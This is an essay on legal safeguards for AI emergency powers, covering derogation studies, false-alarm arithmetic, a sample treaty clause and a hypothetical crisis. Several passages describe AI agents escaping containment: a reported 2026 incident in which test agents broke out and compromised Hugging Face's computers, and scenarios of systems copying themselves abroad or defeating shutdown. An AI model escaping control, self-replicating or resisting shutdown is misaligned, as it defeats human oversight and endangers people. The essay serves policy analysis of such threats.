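Treaty derogations are better documented, because governments have to report them. *Emergency and Escape*, by Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, counts 586 derogations by 33 states, 264 of them filed by Peru. Only about a fifth of the states that faced an emergency in a given year had a derogation in force.

Stable democracies with courts that could overrule the government were the most likely to derogate. Hafner-Burton and her colleagues think these governments derogate to reassure voters and judges at home that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. Autocracies have less need to, since nobody can hold them to account. When they do derogate, they tend to do so year after year without specifying which rights they have suspended.

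The effect of a derogation is hard to measure because governments that derogate differ from those that don't in ways that also affect how they treat people. Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, partly addressed this by studying each type of government separately, using data from 1981 to 2008. Autocracies violated more rights while a derogation was in force, including rights that the Covenant forbids them to suspend. Democracies showed no statistically significant change. The crisis, rather than the derogation, may have led autocracies to violate more rights, but either way the list of non-derogable rights failed to protect people living under autocracies, who needed it most.

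COVID-19 offered a better comparison because every country faced the same danger at about the same time. In the spring of 2020, V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* rated 48 countries as being at high risk of democratic decline. Hungary's parliament had just passed a law that let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree without a time limit and made some reporting about the virus punishable by up to five years in prison. Governments that took such measures did not achieve better public health results.

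*Pandemic Pass?* (2024) compares 139 countries over the first fifteen months of the pandemic. Countries that derogated from the Covenant had an 86 to 89 percent chance of setting proper time limits on their measures, against about 66 percent for the others. The results show no measurable difference in respect for non-derogable rights, despite the abstract's claim that derogating countries respected them, and police in those countries may even have enforced the rules more abusively. The researchers say their findings are descriptive and don't establish cause. A government that already planned to end its measures on time would find it easy to promise this in a derogation.

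### Why most accepted claims could be false

Even an honest and competent panel will accept many false claims of emergency if true ones are rare. Suppose one claim in 100 is true, and the panel accepts 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it would accept 9 of the 10 true ones and 99 of the 990 false ones, so only 9 of the 108 claims it accepts, or about 8 percent, would be true.

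These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of AI emergency claims would be true. The table shows how different procedures would change the result:

| Procedure | True claims accepted (of 100) | False claims accepted (of 9,900) | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| One panel that recognizes 99% of true claims | 99 | 990 | 9% |
| One panel that accepts only 1% of false claims | 90 | 99 | 48% |
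| Two panels, and both must accept | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Two panels, and either may accept | 99 | 1,881 | 5% |

Recognizing more of the true emergencies hardly helps, because false claims are so numerous. Rejecting more of the false claims helps a great deal, and adding a second panel helps almost as much, provided its errors are independent of the first panel's. If both panels read the same ministry briefing, the second will tend to repeat the first's errors. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one informant, who later admitted that he had lied, so having more officials read his reports would not have helped.

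Requiring a second panel to agree also raises the number of true emergencies missed from 10 of the 100 to 19. In return, it prevents 891 false ones, or 99 for each additional emergency missed. Defenders of emergency powers are right to insist that this is a terrible trade if a missed emergency means human extinction and a false one means that forty people spend a month in jail.

However, some false emergencies do more damage than that. If one in 99 false emergencies led to a permanent despotism, and this were as bad as extinction, the second panel would prevent about as much harm as it caused. We can't learn the real figure from studying past emergencies. If a panel rejects a claim, the government can also inspect the laboratory and come back with better evidence.

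Requiring more approval for harsher measures makes more sense. One panel's approval could be enough to switch off a company's computers for a few days, while locking anyone up would require both panels. All 90 of the true emergencies that the first panel recognizes would then lead to a shutdown. There would also be 990 needless shutdowns, for which the government could compensate the companies. An 8 percent chance of extinction is easily high enough to justify switching off a machine. But if the government jailed the engineers every time one panel accepted a claim, eleven of every twelve groups jailed would be there because of a false alarm.

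### Warnings about AI emergencies

People who study human extinction have worried about how governments might use their work. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), then researchers at two of the field's main institutes, in Oxford and Cambridge, warn that exceptional actions to prevent a catastrophe carry their own dangers. They also warn that the field's dominant ideas may be especially open to "securitisation", which means treating an issue as a security threat that officials handle through extraordinary measures instead of ordinary politics.

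Part of Cremer and Kemp's concern is how the field defines existential catastrophe. Under Bostrom's influential definition, humanity suffers one if it permanently fails to reach its technological potential. Cremer and Kemp point out that this would include a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. An official who adopted the definition could declare an emergency against people who delay AI as easily as against people who build it. Cremer and Kemp also object that a small, unrepresentative group developed these ideas, and they want more democratic deliberation about them. Their criticism has less force against a government that worries only about people alive today being killed, but it does show that an emergency law should name that danger rather than refer to "existential risk" in general.

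Frazier warns that fear of AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs. Officials should wait for most disasters, such as floods, to happen before using these powers, but they can't wait for extinction. The public therefore loses its easiest way to check whether officials are telling the truth. The best available substitute is to pass ordinary laws early, so that fewer decisions depend on anyone's claim that there is an emergency.

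### The danger of slow institutions

Governments can also do too little. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) criticizes American states for writing rules for the continuous oversight of AI companies but no protocol for a crisis. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 that shows how little time governments might have to respond. OpenAI was testing some 1,200 AI agents that it meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

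All of this would have ended before a legislature that needed a week to meet could convene. But Hugging Face needed no emergency powers to defend its own computers, and jailing OpenAI's engineers would not have stopped agents that were already loose.

Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that he kept, nobody stopped the system. For economic and social harms where a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually legal or institutional. For physical harms and AI agents, it was usually the technical ability to stop the system, which an emergency declaration cannot supply. Only seven of the forty laws and policies he examined contained binding requirements for stopping AI systems, and none fully specified when a system may restart. Few of these incidents resembled a threat of extinction, but they are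 a reason to build the means of stopping AI systems in advance.

### Emergency powers for good ends

The law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos think emergencies sometimes allow useful reforms that a deadlocked legislature would never pass. Under existing doctrine, an emergency measure should be necessary, proportionate and aimed at restoring normal life. In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos defend a different test for measures that change society permanently. Such a measure must have broad cross-party support and must not burden vulnerable groups disproportionately, even indirectly. They would keep time limits and court review, and would apply the test only in stable democracies.

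They argue that few measures would pass their test. President Trump's border wall and President Biden's cancellation of student loans fail. President George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 passes, because the president, the president-elect and leaders of both parties supported it.

Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, reply that crises create a "mirage of consensus", because frightened people support measures they would normally oppose and critics fear looking disloyal. They also think people can interpret the test to get the result they want. For example, Chachko and Linos count the rescue of the car industry as having broad agreement, although the Senate had voted one down and many Republicans were opposed. Schmidt and Kimbrell work for a libertarian foundation that campaigns against emergency powers, but their example is fair.

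Their objection is decisive for detention. Forty engineers have only forty votes, so a government could easily find broad support for jailing them. They are well paid and not an obviously vulnerable group, so the rule about discrimination might not protect them either. Wide agreement is worth requiring alongside necessity and proportionality, but it cannot replace them.

### Safeguards and their record

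A trigger fixed in advance, like those Zhang and colleagues want China to require of AI companies, limits what officials can call an emergency. A government could decide, for example, that it may act only if a system copies itself to computers outside its developer's control. This would also reduce false claims. If the trigger raised the share of claims that are true from 1 percent to 10 percent, 50 percent of the claims a single panel accepted would be true, instead of 8 percent.

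Published evidence lets outsiders find mistakes and lies. In 1942 the American government began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and holding them in camps, saying it could not tell the loyal from the disloyal. The Supreme Court upheld the removal in *Korematsu v United States* (1944). Government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that undermined the military's case, and a court threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction for this reason in 1983. Court review therefore depends on evidence, but it still seems worth having, since Peltz found less abuse in democracies with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

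Giving one body the power to declare an emergency and another the power to act on it reduces the temptation to declare one. President Yoon held both powers, and South Korea was fortunate that its legislators could still reach their chamber to vote down martial law.

Automatic expiry is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Permanent Emergency* observes that constitutions cover how emergencies begin in far more detail than how they end. American national emergencies lapse after a year, but the president can renew them by issuing a short notice. Congress could originally end one by a simple majority in both houses. A 1983 Supreme Court decision invalidated that procedure, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 it voted to end President Trump's border emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

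In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a better way to make emergency powers expire. The president could act alone for a week or two, after which the powers would lapse unless a majority of the legislature approved them. Renewals every two months would need 60 percent, then 70, then 80. A frightened legislature can still approve sweeping powers at the start. In October 2001 the US Senate passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, by 98 votes to 1. But under Ackerman's plan a government would have to persuade more and more of its opponents as the first shock wore off, and keeping 80 percent of a legislature frightened for a year is much harder.

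Compensation gives something back to the people the government wronged and makes officials think about the cost of a false alarm, but it often comes late. In 1988, after many of the prisoners had died, Congress apologized for the World War II camps that held Japanese Americans and granted $20,000 to each survivor.

A guard can follow a list of untouchable rights at any hour without a meeting, expert advice or secret information. But Neumayer's results suggest that such a list works mainly where courts and voters can enforce it. Threshold deontologists will also object that following it would be wrong if torture really were the only way to prevent extinction.

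In a 2003 article, the legal scholar Oren Gross argued that officials who think they must break the law to avert a catastrophe should do so, admit it openly, and let the public decide whether to punish them or approve what they did. Abraham Lincoln did something like this in 1861, when he suspended prisoners' right to challenge their detention while Congress was away. He defended the decision when Congress met and eventually got its approval. Gross hopes that uncertainty about the verdict will make officials careful, and that ordinary law will stay intact because nobody has stretched it to cover the act. His proposal resembles Walzer's account of dirty hands, with the public as judge. But the public may approve of abuse, especially when the victims are unpopular, and with AI it may never learn whether the danger was real.

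These safeguards could be unusually hard to maintain in an AI emergency. The evidence might have to stay secret, because publishing it would teach others to build the dangerous system. Officials might have only hours to act. And the danger might never end, because people will not forget how to build the system.

| Safeguard | If the evidence is secret | If there are only hours | If the danger never ends |
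|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fixed in advance | Outsiders can't check what set it off | Works, if someone is monitoring | Never switches off |
| Published evidence | Fails, unless judges and experts see the full file | Arrives after the act | Goes out of date |
| Separate bodies to declare and act | One body depends on what the other shows it | No time for both to meet | They may get used to agreeing |
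| Rising majorities | Members vote without knowing the facts | Useful only afterwards | A minority can end protection that people still need |
| Automatic expiry | Nobody can tell whether to renew | Works | Renewal becomes a habit |
| Court review | Judges tend to trust the government | Comes after the act | Exceptions become precedents |
| Compensation | Victims struggle to prove their claims | Works, since it comes later | The growing bill tempts governments to stop paying |
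| Untouchable rights | Officials can hide violations | Works | Works |
| Open lawbreaking | Impossible | Works | The exception becomes the normal practice |

Lack of time is the easiest of these problems to handle, because a government can act immediately under a very short time limit and submit to checks a few days later. To handle secrecy, it should give a few trusted outsiders access to everything. If the danger never ends, it should use the first weeks to move its controls into ordinary law.

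### A sample clause for an AI agreement

States that wanted to limit dangerous AI together could put these safeguards into their agreement. A clause might read:

1. An AI emergency exists only if an AI system has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, or has defeated an attempt to shut it down, and could kill most people or permanently remove human control.
2. The safety ministry may halt the system for 72 hours. It must tell the other parties at once, and they must halt any copies on their territory.
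3. Within the 72 hours, a technical panel that the ministry does not appoint must examine the system. If the panel does not confirm that there is an emergency, the halt ends.
4. If the panel confirms it, the halt continues for up to a week while the legislature meets. The legislature may declare an emergency for 30 days by a majority of its members. Successive 30-day renewals need 60, 70 and then 80 percent.
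5. The ministry must publish its evidence within seven days. It may leave out details that would help someone recreate the danger, but both panels, the courts and a committee led by the opposition must see everything.
6. During a declared emergency, a court may order a person's detention only if a second panel, which the other parties appoint, finds that this person could restart the danger and that nothing milder would prevent it. The person must have a lawyer and a hearing within 48 hours. Detention lasts 14 days, and the court may renew it once.
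7. No official may kill people to stop their work, torture anyone, hold anyone in secret, punish work that was legal at the time, postpone an election, or close a court or the legislature.
8. The government may not continue the halted work itself.
9. The government must promptly compensate everyone it detains and every developer it halts, unless a court finds that they broke the law.
10. An official who exceeds these powers must say so publicly within 24 hours and answer for it in court.

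A party to the European Convention would still have to derogate before it used the sixth paragraph.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Monday, monitors at the company with forty engineers show its system sending copies of itself to rented computers abroad. The ministry halts the system by 3 a.m., and by noon the other country has shut down the rented machines. On Wednesday the panel reproduces the behavior in a sealed laboratory and confirms the emergency. On Saturday 410 of the legislature's 500 members vote to declare a state of emergency.

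The ministry then asks a court to detain all forty engineers. The second panel reports that thirty-nine of them could not restart the system without its weights, which the ministry has locked away, so the judge refuses to detain them. The fortieth thinks the alarm is absurd, and he has told a colleague that he kept a copy of the weights and will finish the work abroad. The judge orders him to hand over the copy. He refuses, the panel finds that no milder measure will stop him, and the judge has him detained.

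The police search his home and question him with his lawyer present, but they don't find the copy. After 28 days they have to release him or charge him with an ordinary crime, such as disobeying the judge's order. They charge him, and he gets a trial. The government needs 300 votes to renew the emergency and gets 270, so the emergency lapses. By then the legislature has passed a licensing law that forbids the company to restart the system until it shows the system is safe.

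The copy may still exist. Someone who finds that intolerable could propose torturing the engineer until he gives it up, or holding him for as long as he stays silent. The only evidence that the copy exists is what he told a colleague, so the police would be torturing or holding a man who may have nothing to give them.
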